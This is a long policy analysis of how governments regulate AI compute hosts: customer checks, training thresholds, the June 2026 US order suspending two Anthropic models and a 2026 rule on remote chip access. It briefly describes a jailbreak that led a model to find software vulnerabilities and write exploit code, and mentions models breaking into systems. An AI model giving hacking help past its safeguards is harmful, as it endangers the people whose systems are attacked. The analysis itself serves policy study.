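Under the proposed definitions, some hosts that serve clients in other countries could have fallen outside the rules. The department did not want to count a US company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider. A cloud company that ran its data centers in another country through a local subsidiary could therefore have avoided the direct duties there, although a subsidiary that resold the parent's services might still have counted as a foreign reseller. The draft also limited IaaS to computing resources on which the customer can run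 software of its own choice. Ostler, the imaginary host that sells access to one ready-made model, probably would not have qualified even if it were American. Its landlord probably would not have qualified either, because Ostler controls the hardware. Ordinary inference would not have triggered an AI report, because the draft defined training as a process by which a model learns from data.

The department asked the public whether providers should undergo audits and whether it should approve every identification program itself. Requiring prior approval would have made the rule somewhat more like a licensing system. The draft rule only allowed the department to inspect a written description of the program and point out shortcomings.

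The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports and for that order's duties on resellers, but the 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in place. Customer checks have since returned in US export rules (see the section on the US license for foreign data centers).

### The computing clusters in California's SB 1047

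California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill mainly concerned developers, but it also put duties on operators of large computing clusters, whether their customers were foreign or not. It defined a cluster as machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second that can be used to train AI and can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Executive Order 14110 had set the same two thresholds for clusters that companies must report.

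The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator then had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

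The shutdown duty therefore extended to inference, but only for customers who used enough computing power for a large training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether companies deploy them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection also applies to the cluster duties, which depended on how much computing power a customer used and not on what the customer did with it.

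### What a training threshold misses

Suppose Ostler has 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and that they achieve 34% of this on average. Each chip then performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 38,000 of these chips 90 days. (Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 H100s for the same period and utilization, which implies a lower peak speed.) Ostler has 400 clients, who use ten chips each on average.

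| Case | Operations that one provider sees | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run at one provider | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% | Yes |
| The same run, split equally between three providers | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | No |
| All of Ostler's clients together, in one year | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 43% | No |
| One average client of Ostler, in one year | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.1% | No |

An average client would need more than 900 years to reach the threshold, even if inference counted toward it. Ostler would not have qualified as a computing cluster under SB 1047 either, because its chips together reach only 4% of the required speed.

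Yet ten chips are enough to run a large model that somebody else has trained. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a number learned in training) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, ten chips can process about 1.5 billion tokens a day. They often process fewer in practice, but an attacker needs far fewer than that. The intrusions in Irregular's tests usually came after hundreds of steps. An attempted break-in with 500 steps and 100,000 tokens per step would take about 10¹⁹ operations, or one ten-millionth of the threshold.

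Splitting a training run among providers is harder. If the customer uses three providers one after another, each sees a cluster that is fast enough for the whole run, only for a shorter time. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track speed as well as total computation. If the customer uses all three at once, each sees a third of the speed, and the providers have to share information. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

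Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing power as the last. With a threshold slightly above current models, a customer would need more than ten providers to hide such a run, and few companies can supply clusters of that size. This argument works for a run of 10²⁷ operations but not for the one in the table, which exceeds the threshold by only 20%. It also does not apply to inference, because machines that answer separate requests need not exchange data, so a customer can spread them over ten providers and lose little.

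### Objections and replies

Reports to a government could undermine the privacy that cloud companies promise their customers. Egan and Heim reply that their threshold needs only billing data. Heim and colleagues add that the customers in question are companies, which EU data protection law shields far less than individuals. These arguments are only partly convincing, because the 2023 scheme would also have providers collect the home addresses and dates of birth of key personnel and owners.

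The problem is worse across borders. The EU's highest court struck down two successive agreements on data transfers to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues propose that a US provider report instead to the allied government of the customer's country, which might then share some of the information with the US government. In Ostler's case, the host in state A would report to state C about C's own companies, giving C information that it currently has little power to obtain.

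Cost is another serious objection. Complying with rules on financial crime cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden because their threshold covers a handful of customers at the largest cloud companies, and Microsoft had itself called for KYC. This argument does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which covered every account. The Department of Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and that each would spend $9,440 on developing a program and about $39 on checking each new account. The department assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which looks low for a large cloud provider. Heim and colleagues did not defend the broad version, and noted criticism that it would do little against cyberattacks, harm privacy and make US providers less competitive.

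Some companies and groups that commented on the department's earlier plans thought determined hackers would get around identity checks. Shell companies and forged documents make this easier, and AI can now help with the forgeries. Heim and colleagues answer that a provider that checks only a few very large customers can investigate them more thoroughly than one that has to check everyone.

Customers might also move to providers abroad, as commenters warned the department. Egan and Heim agree that the United States cannot shape the market alone for long. They propose common standards under an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that refused to join could lose access to American chips. Heim and colleagues concede that this might hurt the US chip industry and works only while the United States and its allies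 keep their lead in advanced chips. Some governments may also want looser rules to attract data centers, much as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. A host state that introduces customer checks on its own has even less leverage if it makes no chips.

### Customer checks for inference

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme and mentioned it only as a possible subject for later policy. Inference needs a different kind of threshold. A training threshold counts the operations used to train one model, as a rough sign of what the model can do. For inference, according to Heim and colleagues, computing power indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. The limit would therefore have to be a rate, such as operations per day. But a bank that summarizes millions of documents would exceed such a limit long before the attacker in the example above would.

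Heim and colleagues list other features of a deployed model that could trigger oversight, including internet access and the ability to act with little supervision. For a host like Ostler, the most practical trigger may be which model a client wants to use. Ostler knows which model it offers, so it could check every client who wants a particularly dangerous one, however little the client uses. A company that rents out raw computing power can't do this because it doesn't know which model is running.

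Such a check would have to go beyond the login, which may not reveal who is behind an account. If the client is a reseller with thousands of users of its own, Ostler would have to make the reseller run the same checks on those users, as the Department of Commerce wanted US providers to do with their resellers.

The check would work better for closed models than for open-weight ones. A client who objects to the questions can find another host for an open-weight model, or rent chips and run the model itself. The developer of a closed model decides which hosts may offer it, and can require all of them to run the same customer checks, whichever country they operate in.

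## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026

A government with power over the developer of a closed model can influence all of the model's hosts at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide the same evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

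### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two products on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

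Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on to US officials. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and Anthropic refused.

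The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

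On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again without a license. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the order. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the license requirements again.

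The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving government evaluators access to some new models and their safeguards before release, and providing computing power for government tests.

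Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### What happened on the cloud platforms

AWS runs the models on Bedrock, so it had to cut access there itself. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status page, gives the time of AWS's notice as 9:26 pm Eastern Time, about four hours after the letter arrived. AWS told clients that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the US directive. It said that other models still worked, linked to Anthropic's statement and gave no date for restoring access.

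Pingoru's copy of the notice and a second copy, IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), list only the Northern Virginia region as affected. A client abroad that watched only its own region's status may therefore have missed the notice. When AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock, it advertised regional data residency (AWS, 2026), which let clients choose where AWS kept their data but did not protect their access to the model.

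AWS also sold Fable 5 through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and could switch off without AWS's help. Anthropic could probably have done the same on Microsoft's platform, if it already operated Fable 5 there in June. Google would have had to act to withdraw the model from Google Cloud.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a notice to its clients, and no public account gives the time when those clients lost access. The State of AI, an industry news site, reports that Microsoft's services went offline in the same way as AWS's, and that enterprise contracts gave customers no protection. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to restore access on all three clouds as quickly as possible, which implies it had withdrawn the models from all three. Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again by July 1, when the cloud consultancy Classmethod tested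 it in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

### Whether answering a foreign user exports the model

US export law allows the Department of Commerce to require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export," to that person's home country.

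Companies usually learn from published rules what needs a license. But the department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs one, effective immediately and without public consultation. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

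Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two main grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

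Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that neither provision establishes that using a model over a network exports it. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of other software as outside export law, provided the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

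The department may change its interpretation. But in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access (see the next section), so the House evidently doubted that the department already had this power.

Much depends on what exactly the government wants to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

| Controlled item | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
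|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain such outputs | Justifies a ban on all use only if the safeguards do not work |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

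The government could get around the old opinions by relying on the models' outputs, which users clearly do receive. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that his letter did not identify any item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

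To justify controlling access itself, the government could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

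This argument is strong for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because the object code exemption covers only deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country is still an export. The advisory opinions still favor Anthropic, however, because a user abroad who prompts Fable 5 receives neither source code nor object code.

The legal case for controlling a foreign host is probably stronger than the case for controlling a foreign user, because a host may hold the model's weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights. Reddie assumes that the weights of such models stay in the United States, but AWS keeps separate copies for each region. If AWS ran Fable 5 in a region outside the United States, the weights had left the country, and the government could call that transfer an export without settling whether prompts and replies are exports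 too.

Even if access counts as an export, the order was much broader than its legal grounds. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. Procedure is also in question. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed section 4817's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and if not, what allowed him to skip it.

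### The Legion LegalTech suit

A federal court in Washington nearly had to answer some of these questions after Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the government over the order on June 23. Legion had used Fable 5 to build its software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company called the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because its field moves too fast for it to make up the lost time, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

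Legion asked the court to set aside the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model and its outputs may be "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under a separate law on economic emergencies. Anthropic was not a party to the case and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

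Legion dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether model access is an export, and the department can make the same claim again.

Legion's situation also shows why customer checks would not have allowed a narrower shutdown. A know-your-customer check would have identified Legion as an American company but would not normally have shown Anthropic or AWS that a Canadian in Canada was using the account. To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every individual user, including its corporate clients' employees. The June 26 exemption avoided this problem because it named organizations and covered their foreign employees.

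### One order for every host

The United States ended a service in every country where clients used it, without needing the agreement of any host or client state. A license from the host state would not have prevented this, because it permits a company to run a model but does not oblige the developer to supply one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. Those allies also had to wait longer to regain access than the American organizations that received the first exemption.

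Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models. The developer state thus learned of a possible danger from a host, while other states whose companies used the same model had to rely on public statements after the shutdown. A host state that wants such information would have to require its hosts to report serious flaws in the models they run.

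The order did not test how far the power extends, because AWS, Google and Microsoft are all American companies. With a foreign host, the developer's state may need the host state's help. Suppose state B sends the same letter to the developer of the model that Ostler runs. The developer asks Ostler to shut the model off, but the weights are on Ostler's machines in state A. If Ostler refuses, the developer can sue for breach of contract and withhold future models, and B can restrict Ostler's supply of chips. These measures would not turn the model off the same evening, though the developer might be able to do so if it had kept a technical means of disabling it. A could order Ostler to comply if it had a law for that purpose, or it might forbid Ostler to comply.

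Such an order would also achieve little against open-weight models, and the United States cannot issue one to a developer in China. Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and could write the same demonstration of an attack.

### The case for the power, and the charge of licensing without a statute

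The main argument for such a power is speed. If a closed model has a flaw, every company that hosts it may be passing that flaw on to clients, and one order to the developer withdraws the model from all of them within hours. If host states acted one by one, the model would stay available somewhere for much longer.

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four who questioned Lutnick, argued for a kill switch in August, after the disclosures that models had broken into real systems (*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)).

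The evidence for using the power in this case looks weak. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

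Critics also object to how the government acquired the power. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with AI developers and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later his Commerce Secretary required a license. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, connects this to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners on June 26, then launched it broadly after the administration agreed in July. The think tank argues that after Anthropic's experience no developer could treat such a request as voluntary.

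The charge is partly right. The letter to Anthropic imposed a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense, since the company needed permission that the department could refuse or withdraw. The requirement formally covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it also determined whether Americans could use the models. OpenAI needed no license, and an informal request does not carry the same penalties. But the difference may matter little in practice. Even after the license requirement for Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, at home and abroad, should get the model.

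An ordinary licensing system would also have criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The four House members asked Lutnick what the criteria were for lifting the order and who would decide. His public explanation, according to Fortune (2026), was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not tell from this what it must do.

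The lack of criteria also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

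Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a process into law. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the decision. Mayer Brown mentions that the department could take a more modest step without a new statute by publishing the technical parameters that concern it, so that the same control applies to every developer.

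These proposals would protect developers and American customers better than the June letter did, but they would do less for other countries. A foreign government would know the rules in advance but still have no say in the decision and no right to a warning before its hospitals or banks lost a model.

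## The US license for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies

The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic and all three cloud platforms were American companies. The United States has less direct power over a foreign host, but it can attach conditions to the host's chips. Since November 19, 2026, the operator of a data center abroad may need a US license before giving Chinese companies access to large numbers of advanced AI chips, even if the operator is not American and bought the chips lawfully.

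The requirement is part of "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

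### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

A year after the first restrictions on chip exports to China, BIS extended them to third countries. From late 2023, companies needed a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not state whether a data center that rented its chips to a Chinese company held them "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there sold computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

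In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporters would have needed a license for every destination, though 18 allies and partners could have received chips under an exception. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved applications up to a national cap.

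The AI Diffusion Rule also contained something close to a license for hosts, called "validated end user" status, which data center operators could apply for. Operators from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centers anywhere except countries under a US arms embargo. They would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries. Other operators could get approval for particular locations, up to a fixed scale. Both groups would have had to meet eligibility requirements, accept restrictions on their activities and report to BIS. The program allowed for cases where different companies own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them, as with Ostler and its landlord.

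In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and several allies had opposed. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the program for validated operators and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. The Commerce Department can still try to control a particular model by letter, as it did in June. BIS therefore replaced a scheme based on who runs a data center with one based mainly on who its clients are.

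Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The House passed it in mid-January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. WilmerHale still described it as a proposal on November 18. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

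### The trigger in section 744.24

The new license requirement is in section 744.24 of the US export regulations. A company needs a license when all three of these conditions hold:

- It exports advanced AI chips or the servers that contain them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Related software and technology count too.
- It knows that they will go to a data center that provides, or is expected to provide, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules.
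- The data center provides this access "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company with its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

There are 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). China matters most here because its companies rent so much computing power abroad. For this purpose China includes Hong Kong, and a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

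Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change of use as a "transfer", a term that normally refers to goods changing hands. If a data center in Norway has only European clients and then signs up a large Chinese one, its chips have been "transferred" even though they stay in the same rack with the same operator. The company that holds the chips then needs the license, even if it had no part in the original export. This lets BIS regulate remote access without having to argue, as it did with Anthropic, that access is itself an export.

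US export law normally exempts a foreign-made product if US parts make up only a small share of it. This exemption does not apply to a server with US chips when a company knows that the server will be used for restricted clients above the threshold.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS applies the threshold to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese client's chips between two linked buildings.

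No license is needed when a Chinese online retailer or social media company rents chips for a commercial recommender system, which suggests products or content to users, but use of this exception must be reported to BIS.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 TPP. The threshold is therefore

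12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for the H100 and the H200, citing TechCrunch. With chips that had three times the TPP, 250 would reach the threshold, so it will cover smaller clusters as chips improve unless BIS raises it.

This threshold is far below what developers use to train a frontier model. At the utilization assumed earlier for Ostler, 750 H100s would need more than twelve years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could process up to about 110 billion tokens a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Unlike the threshold that Egan and Heim proposed, this one applies whether the client trains a model on the chips or only runs one.

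TPP also measures how fast the chips could work, and the threshold, as the law firms describe it, doesn't depend on how long a company rents them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for ten years is under the threshold, even though it gets about 3,200 times as much computation as one that exceeds the threshold by renting 800 for a day.

Now suppose that Ostler, which has 4,000 H100s, or 64 million TPP, takes on clients from outside state C.

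| Client | TPP available to the client | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company with 700 chips | 11.2 million | No |
| One Chinese company with 800 chips | 12.8 million | Yes |
| One Chinese company with 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 100 Chinese companies with ten chips each | 160,000 each, 16 million together | Depends on whether BIS adds them up |
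| One Japanese company with 3,000 chips, which does no work for restricted companies | 48 million | No |

The fourth case should concern Ostler most, because its clients use ten chips each on average. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the rule requires a host to add up the computing power it gives to separate restricted clients. If it does, Ostler reaches the limit with its 76th average-sized Chinese client; otherwise, Ostler could fill its data hall with small Chinese clients and never need this license. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural and is meant to limit large volumes of computing power, which favors adding them up, but a host would be unwise to rely on either reading until BIS clarifies the rule.

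Ostler has a further problem because its clients buy answers from a model and do not rent particular chips. The same machine may process requests from Shanghai and Tokyo within a second of each other. Ostler would have to convert each client's requests into a share of its chips, and decide whether to base that share on average use or on the busiest hour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring chip use across all their customers.

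### Clients that work for a Chinese company

A host may need a license even if none of its own clients is Chinese. According to its explanatory introduction, the rule can apply to a host when a client from an unrestricted country trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in training one, or provides a model to such a company.

Suppose a software company in state C rents 1,000 of Ostler's H100s to train a model for a manufacturer in Shenzhen. Ostler has dealt only with the software company, which has no Chinese owners. Ostler still needs a license if it knows that the chips, which total 16 million TPP, are being used for a Chinese company. It would probably also need one if the software company did only the last stage of the training.

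The third possibility is much harder to manage. Suppose the software company has finished its model and now uses the 1,000 chips to sell access to customers around the world, including one in Shanghai. It is providing a model to a Chinese company, but that customer's requests may occupy only two or three chips. A sensible reading would count only the computing power that serves the Shanghai customer. The broadest reading would count all 1,000 chips, so a single Chinese customer could make the whole service subject to a US license.

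Either way, Ostler needs to know about its clients' customers, and its contracts may not give it the right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that data centers may have to amend their contracts with clients, and that the clients may have to amend their contracts with their own customers. The software company may dislike sharing its customer list, which is commercially valuable and which Ostler could use to compete with it. The draft rule on customer checks from January 2024 would have raised a similar problem for resellers, but its duties started with American providers, while the new rule also applies to foreign hosts.

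### What a supplier has to ask

The license requirement depends on knowledge, but a host that avoids asking questions for that reason takes a risk. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Section 744.24 also requires a supplier that ships chips to a foreign data center to first obtain "sufficient information" about how the data center checks its customers, including how it finds out whether anybody in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center does not provide this information, the supplier has a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before the sale, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

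For Ostler, this would work roughly as follows:

1. Ostler orders 200 more chips from a dealer.
2. The dealer asks how Ostler checks its clients' ownership, and keeps the answers on file.
3. If the answers satisfy the dealer and reveal no restricted service above the threshold, it may ship under section 744.24 without a license. It must tell Ostler that a later change of use may require one.
4. If Ostler refuses to answer, the dealer either gets a license or cancels the sale. If it ships anyway, BIS can presume that it knew.
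5. If Ostler later gives Chinese companies more than the permitted computing power, Ostler has to get the license itself.

The threshold applies to how much computing power the data center provides, regardless of the size of the order. If Ostler already provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the dealer seems to need a license even for a single server.

This is a clever way to get foreign hosts to check their customers. BIS has no inspectors in state A and may never have heard of Ostler, but Ostler has to satisfy a dealer each time it buys chips. Wanting the sale gives the dealer some reason to accept weak answers, but the presumption of knowledge counters this by making ignorance dangerous for the dealer. False answers are harder to deal with, because an honest dealer may believe a host that hides a Chinese owner behind a shell company. The host also feels the pressure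 only while it needs more chips. After that, it still has a legal duty to get a license, but BIS may learn of a change of use late or not at all.

### The deadline of February 17, 2027

Hosts that already served Chinese companies when the rule appeared need a license if they provide a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies. They must get it within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough, so hosts depend on how quickly BIS processes their applications. Comments on the rule close only 29 days before the deadline, so a host that waits for BIS to respond to them will probably be too late.

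Lawyers disagree about who has to meet the deadline. Jones Day applies it to hosts above the threshold of 12 million TPP, and Morrison Foerster also reads "significant" as meaning above that threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't expressly define the term or explain how the deadline fits with the general license requirement, which applies to transactions. A host that provides 9 million TPP to a Chinese company probably doesn't have to act by the deadline, but it cannot be sure.

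BIS also claims that renting out chips to Chinese companies in this way was already unlawful, arguing that the 2023 wording about chips "for an entity" in China covered computing services. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls this position retroactive and predicts that it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster considers the claims about past services significant but contestable, and warns data center operators about the risk of enforcement.

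The companies have a fair complaint, because BIS's earlier advice had treated computing services as outside export law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes other guidance in which BIS dated the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies to November 2023, but did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with export law. An operator with Chinese clients could easily have read this as permission.

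The claim about the past also makes the deadline harder to meet. To get a license, a host would presumably have to describe the service it wants to continue, and BIS may regard that service as a violation that began years ago. Some hosts may decide it is safer to drop their Chinese clients and say nothing, which would end those services without the United States learning much about them.

### Five countries with a broader license requirement

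For five countries, BIS added a second requirement that does not depend on whom the data center serves. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to transfer them within those countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the reason as an unacceptable risk that chips will end up with companies or countries that may not have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. (The United Arab Emirates has a separate license requirement with an exception for approved entities; see the section on the Gulf states.)

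If Ostler were in Malaysia and had no Chinese clients, its dealer would still need a license for every new shipment of advanced chips. Shipments to an American cloud company there would not need one, because the rule exempts recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent company headquartered there. The exemption requires monthly reports to BIS. It applies only to the country requirement, so the American company would still need a license under section 744.24 if it served Chinese clients above the threshold.

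The law firms disagree on who files the monthly reports. Morrison Foerster names the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the American recipients. BIS has posted reporting instructions on its website and warns that they may change.

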